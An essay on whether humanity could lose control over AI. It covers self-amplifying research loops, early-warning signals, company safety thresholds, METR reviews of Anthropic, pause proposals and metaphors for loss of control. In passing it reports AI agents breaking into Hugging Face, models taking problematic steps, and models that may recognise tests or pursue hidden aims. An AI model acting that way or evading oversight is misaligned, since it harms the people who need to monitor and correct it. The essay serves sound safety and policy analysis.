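So after Russell's earlier transition, the present course leads to loss of control unless somebody changes it. A group that can slow development enough can still avoid that outcome, but the transition is a point of no return for a group that can do nothing about the speed, as in Kokotajlo's first scenario, where there is no time to persuade the other developers.

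A group could also try to solve the control problem faster. Russell says that staff at AI companies tell him they are "not really even working on it", because they have to get the next model out before their competitors do. If that is right, the 10 years in the example partly reflect how little effort companies are making. With more effort the figure might fall to 5, which would give people enough time without a slowdown. Nobody knows the real figure, and the people Russell talks to are only giving their opinions. If the control problem has no solution, no slowdown will be long enough, and people can avoid losing control only by never building such systems.

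Slowing development could also slow safety research. Researchers may need advanced models to learn how such models fail, and they increasingly use AI to do the research. If loss of control were 6 years away and a solution 10, halving the speed of both development and control research would push them to 12 and 20 years, and the solution would still come too late. A slowdown helps only if it slows safety research less than the rest of AI development.

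A single company has much less power over the speed than governments do. Russell compares the companies' chief executives to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all stopped. An executive who paused alone would lose his investors and his job, and the other companies would continue. According to Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. It may therefore be too late for any one company to turn back alone, but not for all of them to do so together.

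It is unclear who could bring them together. One chief executive told Russell that governments would not intervene until there had been a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that he considered this the best case. In the worse case, governments would do nothing until a much larger catastrophe, which might be irreversible. Even in the best case, the disaster might come too late. If governments could at most halve the speed of development, they would have two years to act, according to the figures in the table, and the disaster would have to happen before then.

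## Whether a threshold could be recognised in time

A plan to act when a threshold is near works only if somebody can tell that it is near. Burtsev finds that the start of self-amplification in the research loop could easily pass unnoticed.

### A crossing that looks like ordinary progress

When a laboratory gets slightly ahead through a lucky discovery, its lead fades if the recursive reproduction number, R, is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. Close to 1, the lead changes very slowly in either direction. Its yearly growth rate is approximately

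λ = vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ),

where v is the speed of progress, σ is how quickly research gets harder, and τ is the delay before an improved system starts to help with research.

Suppose v is 0.5 a year, σ is 2 and τ is half a year. If R is 1.1, λ is 0.1/1.55, or about 0.065, so the lead grows by 7 per cent a year and takes nearly 11 years to double. If R is 0.9, the lead shrinks by 7 per cent a year. An R of 2 would be much easier to spot, because the lead would double in about 16 months.

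To find out whether R is 1.1 or 0.9, an observer therefore has to distinguish a lead that has grown by 7 per cent from one that has shrunk by 7 per cent. If each measurement is typically off by 20 per cent of the original lead, that takes about 36 independent measurements. Each takes a year, and R may change in the meantime.

The speed of progress is easier to observe but can be misleading. With the same figures, a laboratory with an R of 1.1 and a fixed budget speeds up by about 7 per cent in the first year, while one with an R of 0.9 that increases its budget by half speeds up by more than 20 per cent. Anyone who judged by speed would wrongly worry more about the second laboratory, although the first has the higher R.

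Burtsev suggests watching whether each gain in AI's research ability does more than the last to produce the next one. He thinks this could be detected before the most visible acceleration. Checking it would require data from inside the companies, such as how long a development cycle takes and how much of AI's work ends up in the next model. The answer could also come too late, because the brief amplifying phase in Burtsev's weak scenario might be over before anyone had confirmed it.

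### Warning signs before a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem with lakes and ice sheets, and have looked for signs that appear before a threshold is crossed. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) review this work in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, much as a nudged marble takes longer to roll back in a shallow bowl than in a deep one. The next disturbance then often arrives before the last has faded, so the system's variance rises. Each reading also becomes more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation).

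The hysteresis equation, dx/dt = p + x − x³, shows how large these signs can be. Here p represents the conditions that favour human influence, which collapses when p falls below about −0.385. The table assumes a steady stream of very small random disturbances.

| Conditions, p | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance compared with p = 0 | Correlation between readings one time unit apart |
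|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| −0.20 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| −0.38 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

All the signs move in the expected direction, but most of the change comes near the threshold. When conditions are just over halfway there, the variance has risen by only 50%.

Experiments have found such signs in nature. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake dominated by smaller fish and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. The signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

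The research loop should behave similarly. With the figures above, a laboratory's lead takes less than two years to halve when R is 0.5 and about ten years when R is 0.9. If companies' advantages from new discoveries began to last longer, R might be getting close to 1, but the companies could also have become more secretive.

### How the signs can fail

A system can cross a threshold without slowing down first. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes crossings caused by gradually worsening conditions from those caused by random shocks or rapid change.

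In the hysteresis equation with p at −0.20, influence settles at 0.88. A single shock that pushed it below 0.21 would make it collapse, with only weak warning signs beforehand. A war or financial crisis during which a government handed its decisions to AI might do this.

A change that would be harmless if it happened slowly can cause a collapse if it happens quickly. Microbes give off heat as they break down peat soil. In a model by Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues (2011), this heat escapes if the air warms slowly, but if the air warms fast enough, the soil heats itself uncontrollably. Institutions might have a similar limit. Officials who need two years to learn how to supervise a new kind of AI system can keep up if one arrives every five years, but not if one arrives every six months.

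The signs can also appear when no collapse is coming, because variance can rise for many reasons. Suppose they appear before 80 per cent of collapses and in 20 per cent of stable systems. If 5 systems in every 100 are about to collapse, the signs will appear in 4 of them and in 19 of the 95 stable ones, so about one alarm in six would be followed by a collapse.

Studies of past collapses can make warning signs look more reliable than they are. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems whose conditions never got worse. Some collapsed purely by chance, and when only those were analysed, the usual statistics gave false alarms unusually often. This happens because a chance collapse tends to follow a run of shocks in the same direction, which looks much like a loss of stability. Studying only lakes that turned murky, or only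 governments that fell, introduces the same bias. A fair test also has to include similar cases that did not collapse.

### What data on human influence would be needed

To look for these signs in human influence, researchers would first have to measure that influence repeatedly in the same way. Influence depends on what would have happened if people had chosen differently, so records of their decisions are not enough. In the case of the government agency that licenses AI models and relies on an AI evaluator, an independent office could occasionally send the agency test results from a model known to be dangerous and record whether it refused the licence. This would test whether the agency's decisions still depended on safety.

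Researchers would also need to disturb the system. The agency could switch off its AI evaluator for a week every few months and measure how long its staff took to work as accurately as before. If that took four days at first and later took ten, the agency would be losing its ability to recover.

Real incidents could supply some of this information. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. If the companies recorded how long people took to notice and correct each case, a steady increase in that time would be a reason for concern.

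Limited data is a serious obstacle. With 100 readings, an estimate of autocorrelation is typically off by about 0.1, so a rise from 0.14 to 0.27 would barely be detectable. Collecting 100 weekly readings takes almost two years, and the agency might change its AI evaluator several times in that period, which could itself change its staff's accuracy.

A lack of warning signs would not show that people's influence was safe either. In the equation without hysteresis, dx/dt = p − x, recovery takes the same time however bad conditions get. Influence could fall steadily to a very low level without any change in recovery time, because the equation has no threshold.

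### The thresholds that AI companies use

Nobody collects such data on human influence. The closest things in use are the thresholds that the leading AI companies have defined for automated AI research. The table lists them as they stood in 2025 in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Company | What counts as crossing | What the company should then do |
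|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
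| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security and review the safety case, including for large internal uses |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |
| Anthropic, lower level | AI can fully replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Strengthen security and make a written case that it has dealt with the risks of misalignment |
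| Anthropic, higher level | AI makes two years of progress possible in one, compared with the average for 2018 to 2024 | Strengthen security further |

Several of these thresholds concern the speed of progress, which a company can measure reliably only after the fact. OpenAI's speed test, which it calls a lagging indicator, requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means four months, AI will have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 rate before OpenAI can confirm that the threshold has been crossed. OpenAI's other test, whether AI has become a superhuman researcher, could give an earlier warning but is harder to judge.

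The speed tests also don't show whether the loop amplifies itself, since a loop with an R below 1 can double the speed of progress. That isn't a fault in thresholds meant to limit danger, because a sudden doubling could be dangerous whatever caused it.

Anthropic has since changed its policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a claim by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the policy's third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a further update to the threshold for automated AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but revising it while models are approaching it makes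 it harder for outsiders to tell whether they have crossed it. If the threshold also no longer commits the company to anything, it can only be used to measure the models.

None of these thresholds measures human influence. People could keep their influence after a company had passed all of them, or lose it before any company had passed one.

A figure that Anthropic began to publish in 2026 comes somewhat closer. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. This shows how quickly people are moving from doing the work to supervising it, but not what their supervision achieves. Supervisors might reject every unsafe plan or approve whatever they receive. To find out, Anthropic could insert some flawed plans and count how many its supervisors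 stopped.

The change was also fast enough that a regulator receiving a report every six months could have read "1 per cent" in one report and "26 per cent" in the next.

### What outside reviewers could tell

Even the narrower question of whether a model has crossed a company's threshold has proved hard to answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tests could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on how the results fitted the existing trend and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

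Extrapolating from a trend is reasonable while the trend lasts, but it works badly for detecting a threshold, where the trend would change. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's report has acknowledged limitations, including that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Ecologists don't have the second problem, because a lake behaves the same way whether or not anyone measures it.

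Reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic about what its evidence supports. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

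These two findings are compatible, because an early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low. But almost four months later, reviewers with extensive access to private data could say only that a crossing was plausible. Secrecy does not fully explain their uncertainty. In its separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

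Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) raised a more basic doubt in another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, with less access than METR had in November.

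A reassuring result is more informative when the method detects high risk more reliably. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that the method never raises a false alarm. If it detects a high risk nine times out of ten, a result of "low" reduces the chance of a high risk to about 1 per cent. If it detects a high risk only half the time, the same result reduces the chance to about 5 per cent. A good method also becomes more important as models improve, because their limited ability will no longer be a reason to think the risk is low.

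### Reporting, inspectors and the power to pause

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues offers the fullest proposals for making a crossing easier to recognise. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They stress that an intelligence explosion is uncertain, but conclude, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

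Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half if AI took over all of the research, returns to research effort stayed within the range of recent estimates, and nothing else held progress back. A year of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks, and each quarterly report to a regulator would cover about two and a half years of such progress.

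Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard measurements to governments and outside auditors. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so research could become largely automated before anyone outside knew. Existing laws either don't cover this use properly or don't specify what companies have to measure. The reports would include how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving, which could help detect the start of an explosion. Companies would also report how they spend their research money, information economists need to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

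Other items on the list relate more directly to human influence. Companies would have to report where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, how people oversee it, and how they decide whether to use a new system more widely. Incident reports would show some cases in which oversight had failed.

External auditors could also work inside the companies. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors work at nuclear plants, and to the US regulator that supervises national banks. An inspector who sees the work every day might notice that staff have stopped reading the AI's proposals, a change that would not show up in quarterly figures.

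A voluntary version already exists. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The main difference is that METR is there by invitation, whereas the nuclear regulator has legal power over the plants it inspects.

Recognising that a threshold has been crossed is useful only if somebody can act on it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments, companies and data centre operators to work out in advance how they would pause particular research. They also suggest keeping automated research on isolated networks and developing ways to verify that other countries are following an agreement. They acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one they favour.

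They also propose finding safe ways to use AI in policymaking so that governments can respond faster, but this could weaken human influence. An agency that used AI to read a thousand pages of technical reports might spot a danger in time, but it might also come to depend on AI to judge when AI is dangerous. Regular tests with the AI switched off would help show whether this was happening.

### Deciding before anyone knows

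If nobody can reliably tell when a threshold is near, people still have to decide how cautious to be. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if people will learn more later, keeping the area intact has an extra value, which economists call option value, because it lets people use what they learn.

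Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run its power grid for the next two years. The system has a 70 per cent chance of working well, which would bring a benefit of $10 billion a year, and a 30 per cent chance of working badly, which would cost $15 billion a year. After one year, research elsewhere will show whether the system works well.

On average, using the system is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = $2.5 billion a year. If the government can undo its decision, starting now is worth $2.5 billion in the first year and 0.7 × 10 = $7 billion in the second, because the government keeps the system only if it works. If it can't, the second year is also worth only $2.5 billion. Waiting is worth nothing in the first year and $7 billion in the second, because the government starts only if the research is favourable.

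| | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The decision can be undone | $9.5 billion | $7 billion |
| The decision can't be undone | $5 billion | $7 billion |

Even if its chances of success are the same in both cases, a government should start now if it can change its mind later and wait if it can't. This reasoning applies even when the government doesn't know exactly where a threshold lies, as long as it has reason to think that a mistake might be permanent.

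In this example, waiting is better than starting at once only if the research catches at least 56 per cent of the cases in which the system works badly. If it catches only half, waiting is worth $4.75 billion, slightly less than starting at once. METR's doubts about detection therefore affect the case for delay as well. A pause during which nobody develops better tests may not be worth its cost. If the government could learn how well the system works only by using it, a trial in one small region, with human operators ready to take over, might be better than either choice in the table.

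The usual reply is that delay can also be irreversible. People who die while a medical treatment is delayed can't benefit from it later. A rival might use the year to gain a lead that nobody could reverse. In the example, if waiting carries more than a 29 per cent risk of losing the opportunity altogether, it is worth less than $5 billion and the government should start now.

Amodei makes this kind of argument for Anthropic. In a response that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that efforts to raise safety standards across the industry are "hugely more effective" when a company at the frontier makes them. If Anthropic stopped alone and fell behind, it might lose that influence for good. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and every leading company could use it to justify continuing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown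 calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed with Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

Haste and delay can both close off options, so keeping them open often means acting now. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy for the United States based on this idea. RAND advises the government to spend money now on monitoring AI developers, tools for verifying agreements and emergency plans, because nobody yet knows which policy will be best. Such preparations have drawbacks, including the possibility of abuse that Chan and colleagues raise. But building the capacity to pause a training run doesn't oblige a government to use it, and a government that waits for proof that it needs a pause may not have time to build that capacity.

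## Passengers, drivers and other metaphors

People who worry about losing influence over AI often compare humanity to a passenger. The comparison is vague, because a driver can steer, brake, choose the destination and get out, and a passenger can keep some of these powers. Someone in a taxi gives up the steering but still chooses where to go. Someone on a bus can't change the route but can get off at the next stop. An airline passenger chooses the flight but can do almost nothing after take-off.

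### What a passenger gives up

The phrase "passengers more than pilots" comes from an essay on the newsletter site Substack. An automatic filter on LessWrong rejected a short version, *the park ranger scenario*, for relying on AI writing. The scenario is set in 2078 and follows an 81-year-old man in a mountain cabin. He is healthy, machines look after the forest, and he is "completely, structurally irrelevant". He can still arrange his own life, but he can't steer his society, slow it down or choose where it goes. According to the essay, people today are better off because they have another decade or two to influence who gets "the keys". The essay describes how such a future might feel but offers little argument that it will happen.

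AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) does offer an argument, which begins with self-driving cars. Human driving may soon become rare because machines do it better, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most of the decisions in which competence matters.
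3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

The car example supports the first two steps but not the fourth. Suppose a driverless taxi adjusts its wheel and pedals 20,000 times on a trip, while the passenger makes one decision, the address. The taxi has made 99.995 per cent of the decisions, and the passenger still ends up where she wanted to go. Similarly, the main counterargument that AI Impacts lists is that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks, and that it doesn't seem to have disempowered them.

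The argument therefore depends heavily on the third step, in which the taxi locks its doors or persuades the passenger to go somewhere else. A taxi's skill at driving is no reason to expect it to do either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are better evidence for this step than the behaviour of any car.

Passengers might also choose a bad driver. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. He can interview the candidates and give them trial work, but he can't tell which ones care about his interests and which only pretend to.

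In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) describes a scenario in which the driver is excellent, meaning that AI acts in humanity's best interests, and people still lose their autonomy. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them in their own interest. People could overrule the AI, but they would do worse every time. They would therefore have good reason not to use their influence, but they would lose it only under Krook's further assumption that institutions will come to resist human decisions. His conclusion that this would be a catastrophe also depends on a premise many people would reject, that no reward can make up for lost autonomy.

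### A bus with a brake

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thought the forces behind AI progress were too powerful to stop, but that people could still change the order in which they built things, what they used them for and how they introduced them.

Even then, he thought some slowing down might be possible. If export controls on chips gave democracies a lead of a year or two over China, he suggested, they could use part of it to learn how AI models work internally before going further. Without a lead, he expected any slowdown to be "essentially impossible".

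By June 2026 his company, Anthropic, had gone further, writing in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The companies would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could pause immediately, but in Anthropic's view this would mainly change which company was ahead.

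In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but not to halt training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning stronger ones. He compared learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

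In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he wanted people to slow down as well as steer. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had already put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones.

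The six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The 14-day wait is a weak brake at present because it would lengthen a half-year development cycle by only about 8 per cent. But it would lengthen a four-week cycle by half, so it would matter more as the research loop sped up.

Others doubt that this is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement.

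AI companies are like drivers on a motorway who are all afraid of being overtaken, so a bus, which has only one driver, is a poor image for this disagreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the companies from agreeing on a speed. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes a more hopeful view from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expects voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until companies share safety standards.

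| Use of the image | What people can't do | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| *the park ranger scenario*, in 2078 | Steer, slow or redirect society | Arrange their own lives |
| AI Impacts | Steer, and later choose the destination | Little that lasts |
| Krook | Decide for themselves without doing worse | Overrule the AI until institutions stop listening |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Stop | Steer |
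| Amodei, November 2026 | Stop | Steer and slow down |

None of these metaphors is much help in understanding how to get out of an AI feedback loop. One person may be able to live without AI, as some people live without a car, but she would still live in a society that AI had changed.

"We" is also ambiguous in "we can steer it". Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies and can steer part of AI's development directly. Most people can affect its direction only through their governments, their employers and what they buy.

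### Whether anyone was driving before

All of these metaphors imply that somebody was in control before AI arrived. A sceptic could object that humanity never had such control to lose, since no one decided on the Industrial Revolution or the spread of English.

But people can shape an outcome that none of them planned. Nobody designs a footpath across a field, and no single walker could move it, but its route depends on where people walk. Amodei describes similarly dispersed influence among AI companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate such effects because nobody directs them. His example reflects well on Anthropic, but the mechanism is ordinary.

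Now suppose delivery robots start to use the field and soon make 900 of every 1,000 crossings. The path shifts to suit the robots. People can still walk wherever they like, but their steps hardly affect where the path runs, so they have lost influence even though there was never a driver.

The sceptic is still right that, if influence was always dispersed, "humanity loses control" exaggerates how much control there was to lose. We also shouldn't expect to see a handover, since the robots in the field never took anything from a particular person.

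### Past the event horizon

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, announced that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started".

The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary of the region from which nothing can escape, not even light. The boundary is exact, and for a black hole with the mass of the Sun that does not spin, it lies about 3 kilometres from the centre. A traveller could cross it without noticing. At the horizon of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which has the mass of about four million Suns, the difference in gravity between a traveller's head and feet would be roughly a ten-thousandth of gravity on Earth. No instrument on board could detect the crossing, because the position of the horizon depends on which light will ever get out, and so partly on what falls in later.

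Altman claims that the crossing was easy to miss. He finds the approach of superintelligence "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He doesn't claim that the crossing happened at an exact point, and his description of progress as "one smooth curve" suggests it didn't.

He is ambiguous about whether turning back is still possible. He expects progress to keep accelerating and thinks the least likely part of the work is over, so he may mean that nobody will now prevent superintelligence. But he also wants researchers to solve the alignment problem and society to set broad bounds on how people use AI, and neither would be worth asking for if people could no longer affect where AI was going.

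The evidence supports a much weaker claim than the image of an event horizon implies. People are very unlikely to forget how to build language models, and Barnett counts progress in algorithms among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse. But Altman himself called AI's contribution to AI research only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and 15 months later Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still too weak to sustain its own acceleration. People also still have the option of slowing down, which has no equivalent inside an event horizon. By July 2026, according to Axios, Altman was talking about the "need" to slow AI development, and Anthropic then delayed a training run.

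The lack of weirdness is not evidence for either side. If crossing feels like nothing, so does not crossing.

Amodei objects to a related metaphor that compares building AI to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on what developers and governments do. The same objection applies to the event horizon metaphor, in which the traveller can do nothing useful.

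### The chain reaction

A nuclear chain reaction is the closest match for the research loop, because its threshold has the same form. When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1, just as a laboratory's lead dies out or grows depending on whether its recursive reproduction number is below or above 1.

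In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, to about 1.0006 in the first reactor. The reaction doubled about every two minutes until Fermi ordered the control rods back in. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this reactor in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) to argue that a very small improvement could separate an AI whose self-improvement dies out from one whose self-improvement grows rapidly.

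The analogy works less well for speed. With k at 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. A round in Fermi's reactor lasted roughly a tenth of a second on average, so doubling took about two minutes. A round of the research loop might last half a year, so a lead would take nearly 600 years to double. The analogy therefore wrongly suggests that barely crossing the threshold would be momentous in AI research.

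Fermi's reactor is also a good example of people controlling a process that amplifies itself. Less than 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, some by many seconds. Engineers keep k so close to 1 that the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, which slows it enough for people and machinery to respond. Human review could slow the research loop in a similar way, as long as the loop couldn't run without it. But Fermi's team had the control rods ready before they started the reactor, and they could measure k as they built it. Nobody can measure the strength of the research loop nearly as well.

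An atomic bomb also runs on a chain reaction, which ends by itself. The explosion over Hiroshima scattered the uranium after less than 2 per cent of it had split. Burtsev's brief amplifying phases could likewise do lasting harm before they ended.

### The tipping point

"Tipping point" is harder to match to a model because people use it for different things. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) traces the term's popularity to Malcolm Gladwell, who mostly meant an event that makes something unusual, such as Hush Puppies shoes, catch on. It also quotes Gabrielle Walker, who defines a tipping point as the moment when "internal dynamics start to propel a change previously driven by external forces". This definition is close to Bostrom's crossover, after which an AI system's own work drives most of its improvement.

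*A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (2023) gives a stricter account with four attributes: alternative stable states, nonlinearity, positive feedback and limited reversibility. Not all researchers require all four. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) notes that some definitions of climate tipping include abruptness or limited reversibility and others don't.

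The hysteresis equation for human influence has all four attributes, including a loss that outlasts the conditions that caused it. The research loop has positive feedback, but in Burtsev's model it has no second stable state, and it can drop back below its threshold without intervention. Calling that threshold a tipping point wrongly suggests that crossing it is hard to undo.

Krook uses the phrase for the point after which relying on human decisions no longer makes sense. Whether this is a tipping point in the strict sense depends on what happens to people's skills. Suppose people get a certain kind of decision right 80 per cent of the time, and AI improves from 70 to 90 per cent. People hand the decisions over when the AI passes 80 per cent. If a cyberattack later cuts the AI's accuracy to 75 per cent, they can take the decisions back. But if their own accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent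 through lack of practice, they do better by staying with the damaged AI.

The loosest use comes from Axios, which wrote in July 2026 that momentum for a pause had reached a "historic tipping point". The phrase meant little more than that many people now supported a pause.

Diagrams, which often show a system as a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys, can add to the confusion. *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points* (2024) points out that uncertainty about where the system is now, or where it will be, is difficult to draw. A picture with a sharp ridge can therefore give the impression that the location of the threshold is known.

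Climate scientists have argued about whether the phrase "tipping point" does more harm than good. Robert Kopp and his co-authors wrote in *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) that it can mislead, because most people take a tipping point to be an abrupt change. An ice sheet might quite suddenly become bound to melt but then take centuries to do so. Kopp and a larger group went further in *"Tipping points" confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024). They argued that the phrase lumps together processes that work differently, and that such uncertain and abstract thresholds do little to prompt action. They also thought it led people to confuse policy targets, such as a limit on warming, with properties of the climate itself.

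In *Climate tipping points: too risky to bet against* (2019), Timothy Lenton and colleagues define urgency as the time people need to react divided by the time left to prevent the outcome, and say that control is lost when this ratio is above 1. If it takes 30 years to stop emissions and only 20 remain, the ratio is 1.5. They argue that even then, people may influence how fast the damage builds up.

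Both sides have ideas that apply to AI. Lenton's ratio is almost the same as Russell's comparison of the time left with the time needed, and it requires no sharp boundary. Kopp's distinction between becoming bound to a change and undergoing it also applies, since Kokotajlo's point of no return could come years before any takeover. A government cap on computing power would be a policy target, which might be far from a real threshold.

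### Whether metaphors change people's minds

Lawyers and officials reason from comparisons. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023) and described cases in which the choice of analogy affected internet regulation. He warns against adopting an analogy without examining what it implies.

Experiments on ordinary readers are less conclusive. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. In one experiment, 71 per cent of those who read that crime was a "beast" favoured stronger enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those who read that it was a "virus". Most people said the crime statistics had influenced them, although both groups had read the same statistics.

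In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Gerard Steen and colleagues reported four follow-up experiments that failed to find this effect. They added a version without either metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and they found the effect again with updated materials. These inconsistent results are a weak basis for predicting how a metaphor will change views on AI policy.

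Research on AI metaphors has mostly concerned AI products. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had 260 people work with what they thought was an AI assistant, though a person was secretly operating it. People rated it more highly when the researchers introduced it with a metaphor that suggested low competence, such as a toddler, perhaps because it then exceeded their expectations. In *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 responses from Americans. The metaphors people used for AI helped predict how much they trusted it, but people may choose friendly metaphors because they already trust AI.

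Neither study tested metaphors of drivers, horizons or tipping points, or asked about slowing AI down. An experiment could give all participants the same facts about Anthropic's six-week delay, but call the public "passengers" in one version, "drivers with a weak brake" in another, and use no metaphor in a third. It could then ask participants whether they support a pause. If support differed between the versions, the choice of metaphor would matter politically as well as analytically.
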